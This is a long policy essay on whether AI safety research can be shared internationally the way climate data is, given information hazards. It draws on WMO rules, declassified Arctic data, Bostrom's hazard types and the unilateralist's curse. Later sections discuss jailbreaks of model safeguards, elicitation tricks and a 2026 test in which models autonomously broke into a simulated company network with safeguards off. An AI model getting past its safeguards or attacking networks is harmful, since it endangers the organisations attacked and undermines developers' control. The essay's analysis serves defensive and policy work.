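# Information hazards as a limit on open international coordination of AI safety research

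## How climate science shared its data, and why AI safety may not be able to

International coordination of AI safety research means that scientists and governments in different countries study the risks of advanced AI together by agreeing on what to test, running comparable tests and pooling the results. Climate scientists have worked this way for decades, largely by publishing their data, and their work is the obvious precedent. Whether AI safety researchers can do the same depends on what they would have to share.

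Every six hours, national weather services send each other readings from their weather stations, such as air temperature. Nobody has much reason to hold these readings back, except perhaps to sell them. AI testers, however, might find that a new model can break into a company's computer network without human help. A full write-up would include which model they tested, what instructions and tools it had, and where it got stuck. Other testers would learn a lot from those details, but so would a criminal who wants to break into a network.

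The test result carries an *information hazard*, a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This is hard to reconcile with *open exchange*, which means sharing data and results with everyone, without conditions on their use. Sharing is harder still because companies guard many of the models under study as secrets, and governments increasingly treat both the models and the findings about them as matters of national security. It is unclear how far these obstacles rule out a climate-style programme for AI safety, partly because climate science had more secrets than its reputation suggests.

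### A research programme without laboratories

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) coordinates climate research across borders. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's agency for weather and climate, founded it in 1980 with the International Council for Science, and UNESCO's oceanographic commission became a third sponsor in 1993. WCRP has no laboratories of its own, and *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* (Slingo, New and colleagues, 2018) notes that it does not fund research directly. It has a scientific committee that sets goals and a small planning staff at WMO, and it relies on climate scientists to join voluntarily, which they do because they benefit from taking part.

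The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) coordinated research paid for by national budgets, getting the people who spent the money to fund work that fitted together. Slingo (2019), in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme*, showed the scale of this research with figures for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments. For the fifth report, climate scientists generated 2 petabytes of simulation data, and more than 850 scientists from 55 countries reviewed over 9,200 papers. The sixth was to draw on more than US$4 billion of this research.

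WCRP did this while in fairly poor shape. Slingo and the rest of the 2018 review panel found that it had no up-to-date strategy, that its structure had grown mostly by adding new groups to old ones, and that the shrinking budget for its staff was "untenable". This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build an AI counterpart, since a coordinating body can apparently be underfunded and a bit disorganised and still matter. But WCRP has no money to hand out and no power to give orders, so it depends on material that its participants can share with everyone, chiefly climate observations and the output of climate models.

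Research centres around the world build their own climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. If the centres also ran different experiments, nobody could tell whether differences in their results came from the models or the experiments. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), set up by the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), avoids this problem by having every centre run the same experiments. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation* (2024) describes how this works. Each phase of CMIP has a standard set of experiments, typically simulations of the past and projections of the future under different paths of greenhouse gas emissions. A network called the Earth System Grid Federation makes the output available to researchers worldwide. Around 20 sites keep copies of some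 or all of the data, so that no single site has to serve every request.

CMIP began as a small effort to find errors in climate models. Only about ten groups in the world could run even simple atmosphere-only experiments at the time, according to *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024), which bases a similar project for planets outside the solar system on CMIP. The early experiments set out to document the models' systematic errors, then explain them, then find ways to fix them, and only after that judge how well the models reproduced the real climate.

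An international AI safety programme would want to do something similar with AI models, but this is the first point at which the comparison weakens. A climate modelling centre may be slightly embarrassed to publish that its model puts too much rain in the wrong place, but outsiders cannot use the error to cause harm. If an AI company publishes a reliable way to make its model misbehave, outsiders can use it the same day.

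CMIP requires data to be released immediately, for a practical reason. The *TRAPPIST Habitable Atmosphere Intercomparison (THAI) workshop report* (2021) explains that the groups that run the experiments are often not the people who analyse them, so holding the data back would stall the work. In some specialised offshoots the same people do both jobs, and they often agree to an embargo until the first group papers are out. Climate modellers therefore sometimes withhold results from one another for a period agreed beforehand, to protect credit.

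### Essential data and additional data

The exchange of observations has firmer rules. WMO's member states adopted the best known of them, *Resolution 40*, in 1995. Some national weather services had begun to sell data and forecasts, or were under pressure to, and members worried that commercial sales would undermine the free exchange on which every forecast depends. They responded by dividing the data into two classes.

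WMO members "shall" provide *essential* data on a free and unrestricted basis, which a footnote defines as without discrimination and without charge beyond the cost of copying and delivery. They "should" also provide *additional* data, but may set conditions on its commercial re-export, such as resale in other countries. Researchers and teachers should get everything exchanged through WMO free of restrictions for non-commercial work.

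WMO's *Annex I to Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)* lists the data that count as essential, including six-hourly surface reports from a basic network of stations, all available measurements from ships and buoys, aircraft reports, upper-air soundings, reports from the stations that best represent the climate of their region, and severe weather warnings. Together, the essential data were meant to describe the atmosphere at a resolution of roughly 200 kilometres in space and six to twelve hours in time. Members were obliged to supply these data but could negotiate the terms for sharing anything more.

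In 2021 WMO members replaced Resolution 40 with a single policy for weather, climate, water, oceans, ice, atmospheric composition and space weather. WMO (2021) renamed the two classes of data *core* and *recommended*, and kept the difference between "shall" and "should". The 1995 text allowed conditions on commercial re-export, while the new one allows them on the use of recommended data in general, by licence or some other arrangement. Both texts state that governments may choose how, and to what extent, they make data available. The 2021 version also warns that international exchange cannot last without reciprocity.

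The founding documents of open climate data contain a restricted tier and an escape clause. I do not think AI safety can easily copy this arrangement by putting harmless results in the core tier and risky ones in the restricted tier.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sorts data by how much everyone needs them and makes the most needed data free. A scheme for AI would have to sort results by how dangerous they are, and the results that safety researchers most need from one another may well be the dangerous ones.

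### What AI safety researchers would share

An AI model here means a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written code. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Some developers publish their weights, but those that build the most capable models mostly keep theirs secret, for both commercial and safety reasons.

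A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Evaluators set the model tasks and try hard to get it to succeed, using better instructions, extra software tools or many attempts. This is called *elicitation*, and it matters because a model that fails when evaluators make little effort may succeed when they try harder. If the model can help with the harm, or nearly can, the evaluators have a *dangerous-capability finding*. Companies run these evaluations, and so do *AI safety institutes*, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Some institutes now have "security" or "standards" in their names, and several belong to an International Network founded in 2024.

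Countries already cooperate on AI safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes. It also notes that American and Chinese scientists work together on AI more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook the UK as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, but a good deal of the research is still done as climate research is, with people in rival countries writing and publishing papers together.

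The same authors explain why states might still hesitate. Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, a side effect known as a *capability externality*. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves its performance as well as its safety. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve information that bears on national security and could leak to a partner. A partner with bad intentions could also plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in jointly built software. Sharing temperature readings poses no closely equivalent risks.

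### The argument in four steps

The case against a climate-style programme for AI safety runs like this:

1. International coordination of climate research relied on open exchange.
2. Some important results of AI safety research are unsafe to exchange openly.
3. Withholding those results reduces harm.
4. So an open international programme of AI safety research must leave them out.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first shows why the conclusion matters. If openness made climate coordination work, a field that must withhold important results cannot expect to do as well. But if climate scientists coordinated successfully while some of their data stayed secret, the loss of openness may be bearable.

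One of premises 2 and 3 can also be true without the other. Withholding a dangerous result might achieve nothing, because attackers will discover it themselves, or do harm, because defenders needed it. The argument also depends heavily on the word "important", because if the unsafe results are few and marginal, an open programme can drop them and carry on. Even if the whole argument is sound, it applies only to open programmes. Vetted partners could still exchange results under conditions, as states do with some of the data from nuclear-test monitoring.

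### Climate's own secrets

Climate scientists openly share daily weather data and CMIP results, but a good part of what they know about the Arctic comes from data that military and intelligence agencies released from their archives in the 1990s.

American spy satellites began photographing the Earth in 1960, twelve years before the civilian Landsat satellites. Scientists wanted the pictures from the start. In 1978 President Carter asked the CIA to look into declassifying them, but the agency decided that the time was not right. The end of the Cold War led it to reconsider. Al Gore, then a senator, raised the matter again in 1990, and in 1992 the CIA set up a task force of about 70 environmental scientists, later named MEDEA, and gave each of them a high-level security clearance. *The MEDEA Program* is a history of the group by Baker, who helped lead the task force, and Zall, the CIA officer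 in charge of the review. It is favorable, as might be expected, but specific about how the releases worked.

The scientists first got access to the data through security clearances. They read the classified material in an underground, spy-proof facility in Washington, according to *Environmental security intelligence* (2021), a history of the programme. This let them judge what was worth releasing, but the first members had trouble publishing in leading journals because they could not show peer reviewers the data behind their papers. Readers without clearance had to take the results on trust, as they would with any AI finding that only cleared evaluators could examine.

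In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the declassification of more than 800,000 images from the satellites of 1960 to 1972, whose technology was long out of date. Scientists could now compare a 1962 picture of the Aral Sea with one from 1994 and see how far it had shrunk. Newer images were more sensitive because their sharpness would have revealed how good the current cameras were. The agencies reduced these images to a resolution of one metre before releasing them to the public, and engineers developed a process to ensure that nobody could reconstruct the originals. By 1999 the public had thousands of the reduced images.

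The agencies were protecting their camera technology. The glaciers and forests in the pictures were not secret, so the agencies could blur the images to hide the cameras' capabilities and still leave enough useful detail. Something similar could work for AI when the sensitive part of a result is the method behind it. Testers could announce that a model had passed a certain threshold without revealing how they elicited the capability. This works less well when the result alone would help an attacker. If testers announce that a particular model can break into networks, attackers learn which model to try.

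Unlike the weather exchange, MEDEA also depended on patrons. It lost its support when the Clinton administration ended, started again in 2008, and closed for good in 2015, when a CIA spokesman told Defense One that its projects were complete (*CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program*, 2015). Baker and Zall write that after the first closure, satellites kept photographing Arctic sea ice for eight years because nobody had cancelled their instructions.

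#### Sea ice seen from below

US Navy submarines began measuring Arctic sea ice in 1958, because a crew under the ice needs to know how thick it is. They recorded the ice's *draft*, its depth below the waterline, which is about 93% of its thickness. The records were secret until the Navy agreed to release some of them. NSF's *Newly Declassified Submarine Data Will Help Study of Arctic Ice* (1998) announced the first of about 20 cruise tracks and explained that the declassification covered only a swath of ocean roughly between Alaska and the North Pole, known as the "Gore Box".

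*Thinning of the Arctic sea-ice cover* (Rothrock, Yu and Maykut, 1999) compared ice measurements from cruises between 1993 and 1997 with those from cruises between 1958 and 1976. The mean draft at the end of the melt season had fallen from 3.1 metres to 1.8 metres, a loss of about two fifths. Rothrock had expected a thinning of perhaps half a metre, according to NASA's *Climate Clues in the Ice*. The comparison used 29 places where old and new tracks crossed or ran close together. It had few data for the years between the two periods, so it could not show clearly how the ice had changed during that time.

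Further releases filled the gap. *The decline in arctic sea-ice thickness* (Rothrock, Percival and Wensnahan, 2008) used data from 34 American cruises between 1975 and 2000, 17 of them new to the public archive. It applied regression to 2,203 averages, each over about 50 kilometres of ice, to separate year-to-year change from the effects of season and place. The annual mean draft fell from 3.42 metres in 1980 to 2.29 metres in 2000. A later study, which Baker and Zall cite, found that mean ice thickness across the release area, about 38% of the Arctic Ocean, fell from 3.64 metres in 1980 to 1.89 metres in 2008.

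This is good evidence that partial release can be enough. The Navy released data from only one region, years after collecting it, and scientists still got a clear answer to a very important question. But because of the delay, researchers were still arguing in 1990 over whether the submarine data could reveal any long-term change. According to the 2008 estimate, the ice was thinning fastest that year.

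Secrecy also slowed oceanographers' work. From 1985 to 1990, the Navy's GEOSAT satellite measured the height of the sea surface, from which scientists can infer the shape of the sea floor. The Navy released the data in stages, the far south first and the rest at MEDEA's request. The geophysicist Marcia McNutt, who had led an expedition across the South Pacific before the full release, told Baker that her team had been "honestly hunting in the dark".

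#### Pooling data with Russia

Former enemies also shared data on the Arctic. Baker and Zall report that Russian databases held 85% of the world's observations of the Arctic Ocean in the 1990s, and these were not easy to obtain. Russian security agents at Murmansk airport once confiscated the laptop of Sydney Levitus, an American oceanographer carrying ocean data home from an official exchange. Gore, by then vice president, and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, had to intervene to get it back.

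The two men oversaw a commission under which the countries set up an Environmental Working Group in June 1995 to compile atlases of the Arctic from both sides' records. According to NSIDC's *Environmental Working Group Arctic Atlases (EWG)*, the ocean atlas more than doubled the oceanographic observations of the Arctic available to scientists. The sea-ice atlas drew on decades of submarine measurements, which had been worth hiding because knowledge of the ice gives a submarine a tactical advantage.

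The winter volume of the ocean atlas draws on more than 1.3 million measurements of temperature and salinity, but the United States and Russia published mainly gridded averages for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. These averages showed scientists the state of the ocean. The two governments kept the individual observations, which are not available, according to NSIDC's *Environmental Working Group Joint U.S.-Russian Atlas of the Arctic Ocean, Version 1*.

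This is the closest climate science comes to the problem AI safety faces, because it involved two military powers, secret data and a shared interest in the result. Averaging the data helped make the sharing possible, and so did their age. The newest decade in the first atlas had ended years before Gore presented it, and RFE/RL reported that by then both countries regarded the data as no longer vital to their security. AI testers could not wait that long, because the model they had tested would be obsolete and their warning would come too late to help anyone.

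## What an information hazard is

Averaging worked for the Arctic data because the secret information was in the individual measurements. AI testers can use the same method only if the dangerous information in their findings is also in the details, which is often not the case.

### True information, and only a risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from true information that has spread or might spread, such as a working recipe for a poison. The definition excludes lies and mistakes, such as a fake cure that poisons people, though these can also do plenty of damage.

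An information hazard is a risk of harm from true information. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that produced a guide to the concept. When nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers the weaker term "potential information hazard", because otherwise people could call all of biology an information hazard.

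In 2013 researchers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They got permission to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, because someone might have used it to make the toxin. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), other laboratories later examined the bacteria and got results that contradicted the earlier ones on how unusual the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. The sequence was still an information hazard in 2013, because on the evidence of the time it might have helped someone to kill. Whether the researchers were right to withhold it is a separate question, since they also kept it from people who could have checked their work sooner.

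Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover film spoilers and, from a burglar's point of view, the police learning where he lives. So anyone who calls something an information hazard should be ready to say who would be harmed. In arguments about AI safety research, it is usually the public.

### Recipes, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom also sorted hazards by what it is that spreads. Four of his kinds matter for AI safety.

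A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. In AI testing, the equivalent might be the exact instructions and software tools that got a model to break into a company's network. Testers can deal with a data hazard by leaving the data out of what they publish, as the botulinum researchers did.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a capable physicist needs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. In 2018 scientists published an account of how they had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. According to Pandora Report's *Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2024), one of the three reasons they gave for the work was to show that such a synthesis was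 possible. Readers would have learned that it was possible even if the journal had cut the methods.

News that an experiment has succeeded helps an attacker a lot if they had doubted that the work was worth trying, but little if the obstacle is the laboratory work itself. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that experiments of this kind would remain technically hard even after publication, which limits who could misuse them.

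An *attention hazard* can arise from facts that are already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find a good one, and people who discuss their worst vulnerabilities in public shorten that search. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which started a biological weapons programme because American officials were so worried about bioterrorism. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom calls *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former British intelligence officer, "rather dull", but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

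A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom had in mind bad role models and the way an organisation arranges its work, which a rival may imitate without written instructions. A report on a criminal gang might explain how its members divided the work of an attack between themselves and several AI models. That division of labour could be worth copying even if each step was already well known.

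The four kinds can occur together in one finding, and they need different treatment. Testers might see a model break into a network by running a hundred copies of itself that leave notes for one another. They can remove the data hazard by deleting the commands, but readers will still learn that shared notes help, which model to use, and how to organise the copies. To keep the idea from spreading, the testers would have to withhold the finding itself or show it to fewer people. If the idea is already out, withholding it achieves nothing, but they can still avoid drawing criminals' attention to it with a press release. Averaging, as in the Arctic example, would help only with the commands.

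### Four things people confuse it with

*Classified information* has a legal status that officials give it. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets American officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, and officials must be able to describe the damage its disclosure would do. A student who works out at home how to disable a city's water pumps has found an information hazard, but officials cannot classify it under the order. A leak does not automatically end classification, so a secret cable about trade talks that ended long ago may remain classified even after every newspaper has printed it and another copy would harm nobody.

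AI test results can be both. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, directed several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

*Trade secrets* protect their owner's position in the market. For example, the prices an AI company pays for its training data would be useful to competitors but not to terrorists. Bostrom counted the loss of such secrets as a hazard, but gave it a separate name, intellectual property hazard, because the harm falls on the company. Martinez (2025), writing about California's AI transparency law, notes that developers often license other firms' information when they build and evaluate models, typically under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator may therefore withhold a harmless detail because a contract requires it.

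*Dual-use research* is research that can be used for good or harm. Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and found in 2001 that the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Their work was dual-use, and their result was also an information hazard, because someone might try the same change on smallpox. A textbook method for growing bacteria is also dual-use, but reprinting it adds no risk. The password to a power station's control system is an information hazard but not research. Lewis and colleagues described American oversight rules as applying to seven kinds of experiment on a list of dangerous organisms, and thought it easy to imagine hazardous work that the rules didn't cover.

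Another category is *embarrassing information*, such as emails showing that an AI company skipped tests it had promised to run. These emails would hurt the company's reputation, but outsiders could not use them to attack anyone. The American classification order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, which suggests that officials are tempted to do so.

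Companies can have mixed motives for secrecy. A company's best elicitation method may be both hazardous and worth a lot of money, and a company with an unsafe model may want to withhold test results both for safety and to avoid embarrassment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) handles this fairly sensibly. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents, and lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. An international group could ask the same of its members, so that a partner who receives a partial report knows whether the rest was withheld because it is dangerous or because it is commercially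 valuable.

### Three hard cases

Publishing a *null result* can help an attacker. Suppose testers find that a model doesn't help with one way of making a poison. An attacker who reads this can rule out that route. If only one of ten routes works and the attacker tries them in random order, finding it takes 5.5 attempts on average. Ruling out one bad route lowers the average to 5, which is little cause for concern, but ruling out eight lowers it to 1.5.

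A single null result may be nearly harmless, but a full table of them points to what does work, and an international testing programme would want to compile full tables. The American classification order addresses this problem by letting officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection. However, enough null results might persuade an attacker to give up on the model altogether.

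The next case is a *headline score with no method*, where a government announces that a model succeeded at 90% of a set of hacking tasks and publishes nothing else. The announcement contains no data hazard. Its idea hazard depends on timing, because attackers learn from the first high score that AI can do such tasks but learn very little from the fiftieth. The only other hazard is the attention hazard of pointing attackers to one model. This should matter less while the developer keeps the model to itself, although a high score might also make the model's weights more attractive to thieves.

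The hardest case is a warning that has to name the danger. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests. If a researcher finds a gap in the software, the companies cannot close it until someone describes it to them, and the same description would help an attacker get past the screening. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises against proving that a vulnerability exists by making something harmful, because the demonstration may add to the hazard. This is good advice, but it only limits the damage, because even a shorter warning sent to fewer people will contain some information that is both useful and dangerous.

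### The unilateralist's curse

So far it has been enough to imagine one person deciding whether to publish. In an international group, many people may hold the same finding, and any of them can release it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a hypothetical case in which scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. That scientist meant well, as does everyone in the paper's model. Each person estimates the value of an action to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When the action is in fact harmful, the most optimistic person decides the outcome, and that person's estimate is likely to be further off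 in a larger group. This problem is the *unilateralist's curse*.

If each of *N* members of a group independently has a chance *p* of releasing something that ought to stay private, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten AI safety institutes, each with a 5% chance, the result is about 40%. For twenty, it is about 64%. For a group of ten to be as safe as a single institute with a 5% chance, each member would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.5%.

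National laws do not solve this. A scientist who defers to national rules no longer acts alone, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse then reappears between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. This is especially a problem for information, since a paper published in one country is soon available in all of them. Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether that experiment was a case of the curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred goes ahead with work that should not be done.

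#### When members think alike, or agree to defer

The 40% figure assumes that the institutes decide independently. If all ten follow the same expert, they release together or not at all, and the chance stays at 5%. If they follow the expert half the time and judge for themselves the other half, it is about 23%. Real institutes would probably fall in between, since they read the same papers and talk to one another. Their shared influences make the curse milder but also make their agreement less reassuring, because ten institutes that follow one expert provide only one independent opinion.

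Members can also agree to vote, and to release a finding only if at least six of the ten are in favour. With the same independent 5% chance of error for each member, the risk of a mistaken release falls to about three in a million. But if two members ignore the vote, the risk rises to about 10%. And if the 5% is instead the chance that hackers steal the finding from an institute's computers, voting does not reduce the risk.

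Letting any member of a group block a release creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues show with the vetoes of the UN Security Council. If a warning should go out, and each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Because international bodies often use consensus rules, they may be more likely to block a release wrongly than to allow one wrongly.

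*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse depends on people following their own judgment naively. Suppose that safe and dangerous results are equally common, and that three scientists are each right three times out of four about whether a result is safe to publish. One thinks a result is safe but notices that the other two could have published it and have not. If they would have published whenever they thought it safe, they must both think it dangerous. With two opinions against one, there is only a 25% chance that the result is safe, so the first scientist should not publish it.

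But if everyone reasons like this, silence no longer shows what anyone thinks. The essay's solution is for scientists to randomise. In a group of fifteen who are equally accurate, each one who favours publication should publish about 15% of the time. No government institute will make a security decision at random, and according to the essay a majority vote works better anyway. In practice, a member that wants to publish when no other member does should demand stronger evidence than it would if it were alone.

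#### The objection to deference

The case against this is that groups are often wrong and people already defer to them too much. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, lists people who did good by acting alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that dissenters already risk their funding and sometimes their liberty, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. But it accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

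Bostrom and colleagues accept much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures, and that the vote might have gone differently if it had included outsiders. A reader of the LessWrong essay proposed a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", in which members still form their own views but leave the decision to the group.

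This works better when the members want the same thing, as the model assumes. Suppose one institute in a group of AI safety institutes finds that an AI model sold around the world can help someone make a biological weapon. Some members would come from countries whose companies built the AI model, and others might rely on those companies for access to test it. They might vote for silence because they fear the information hazard or because publication would hurt an important company, and the institute could not easily tell which. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether such votes should include everyone the decision affects. That would include countries with no AI companies and no institute, which could suffer an attack without having seen the finding.

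## Which results of AI safety research are dangerous to share

Most of what AI safety institutes produce is routine material such as definitions, software, forecasts and tables of scores, and they can publish much of it without raising concern. They rarely produce anything as alarming as proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. However, the same document often contains both routine and dangerous material.

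### Two questions and three classes

When the International Network first met in 2024, its members committed to sharing research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what is appropriate. These two institutes learn more than the others because their countries are home to leading AI companies.

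Suppose one of these institutes has something that other members would benefit from. Thurnherr asks two questions about it. Does it include sensitive or proprietary information, such as a company's trade secrets? And could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked? If both answers are no, the institute should share it with the whole network. If either is yes, the institute should keep it from the network for now, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute should decide case by case. Thurnherr sorts the institutes' information into three classes on this basis:

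- "No Brainers" are lessons about running an institute, research agendas, standards for evaluating models and managing risks, evaluation software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- The "Gray Area" holds early safety research, risk estimates and capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, the results of tests on released models, and the results of pre-release tests if the institute shares them after the release.
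- "High Trust" information covers the results of pre-release tests if the institute shares them before the release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and proprietary information such as model weights, training data and algorithms.

Standards and definitions are the safest results to share. Governments have to decide, for example, how much damage makes an event an AI incident and when an AI system counts as having caused one. Criminals learn nothing useful from these definitions. If governments kept them private, companies would face different demands in each country, and some might move to wherever the rules were weakest. Standards for guarding model weights need more care. Bucknall and colleagues think countries could develop these together at a high level, but a description of how one company protects its weights would help a thief.

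Evaluation software is nearly as safe to share. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away Inspect, a platform for running tests on models, so smaller institutes don't have to write their own. However, Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". If ten institutes run the same software, a bug could give all ten the same wrong score.

Risk estimates are a little harder to judge. A forecast that next year's models will be able to plan cyberattacks helps governments prepare, but Thurnherr worries that it may also give criminals a reason to steal such a model. This is a fairly weak argument for secrecy about AI in general, since companies advertise what their models can do. It is a stronger argument for secrecy about a forecast that concerns one particular weapon.

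The risk of sharing test results depends largely on timing. Before a release, the scores could show competitors what is coming, and a company whose scores leak may stop cooperating with the institute unless the law compels it. After the release, detailed results might still point an attacker towards something they had not thought promising. But withholding results then hurts countries where people already use the model and no institute has tested it. In its 2025 tests, for example, AISI found that models with published weights trailed the most capable models by 6 to 10 months, and it has since found narrower gaps. A country without an institute can use such figures to guess how long it has before anyone can download a model as good as today's best, although AISI cautions that they do not predict how soon the most recent jumps in capability will spread.

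*Elicitation methods* are riskier, because the same trick works for testers and attackers. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Evaluators use this instruction, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have since built it into their models. If one institute kept a trick like this to itself, the others would underestimate the models they test. For example, if a model solved 60% of hacking tasks with the trick and 10% without it, an institute that saw only the 10% result might tell its government not to worry.

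Thurnherr has no separate class for weaknesses in safeguards, which may be the most hazardous results. A *jailbreak* is a request worded to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and anyone can paste a published one into a chat window. By Thurnherr's second question, a jailbreak for a model that can do serious harm is High Trust information. But the developer needs the exact wording to fix the problem, and so do other developers whose models have the same weakness.

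One compromise is to publish how often safeguards fail without publishing the requests used to test them. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can't learn from these figures which requests Astra failed to refuse.

Incident reports can be just as sensitive. A detailed account of how hackers broke into an AI company is close to instructions for repeating the attack, and the next group might steal the model weights. If the company says nothing, other companies may leave the same vulnerability unfixed, and governments can't prepare for what someone might do with a stolen model. Thurnherr suggests that institutes could share less detailed reports. Even these would improve on existing incident databases, which rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out,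 and so miss whatever companies keep quiet.

Some High Trust information is only commercially sensitive, such as an unreleased model's score on a French grammar test. Thurnherr puts pre-release results in this class partly to keep companies willing to cooperate, but acknowledges that this matters less if institutes gain the power to demand information. If the law gave them that power, some results could be removed from the class without making anyone less safe.

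### One cyber test, layer by layer

Thurnherr's categories are broad, and the paper recommends that later researchers split them up. An AISI test from December 2026 illustrates why. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest yet. It had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

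AISI published the outermost layer, the *headline result*. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Attackers learn from this which models to try, though the public versions have safeguards, and defenders learn that they need to act soon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then warned publicly, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations. It could hardly have explained why if the result had been secret.

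AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and published the result two weeks after OpenAI published its safety document for the model. In Thurnherr's scheme, the same result was High Trust information before the release and fell into the Gray Area afterwards.

AISI also published the cost of the runs, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) took these figures from the technical report. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a drop in cost of about 60%. These figures may encourage criminals, but they are more useful to a small firm that had assumed nobody would spend $100,000 to attack it, because at $168 many more firms are worth attacking.

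The third layer is the *general method*. AISI wrote that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This description is so general that it would help an attacker very little, but it is useful to other evaluators, because a test that only checks whether a model knows standard techniques would miss this behaviour. AISI also described the test's limits, including that no security staff were watching the network and that a setup mistake had given the models more access than intended. AISI published the results in both the announcement and a public technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

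The next layer is the transcripts, the full record of what the models did. Thesis9's article on the findings includes none. Other evaluators would have good reason to want them, because published results seem to conflict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the evaluator Irregular, concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the same model broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run.

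The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", or one may have given the model more time or a better start. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra barely improved at evasion, scoring 52% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and AISI's test had no defenders to evade. A third institute with both sets of transcripts could probably work out why the conclusions differ, and could also see how far the models relied on AISI's setup mistake.

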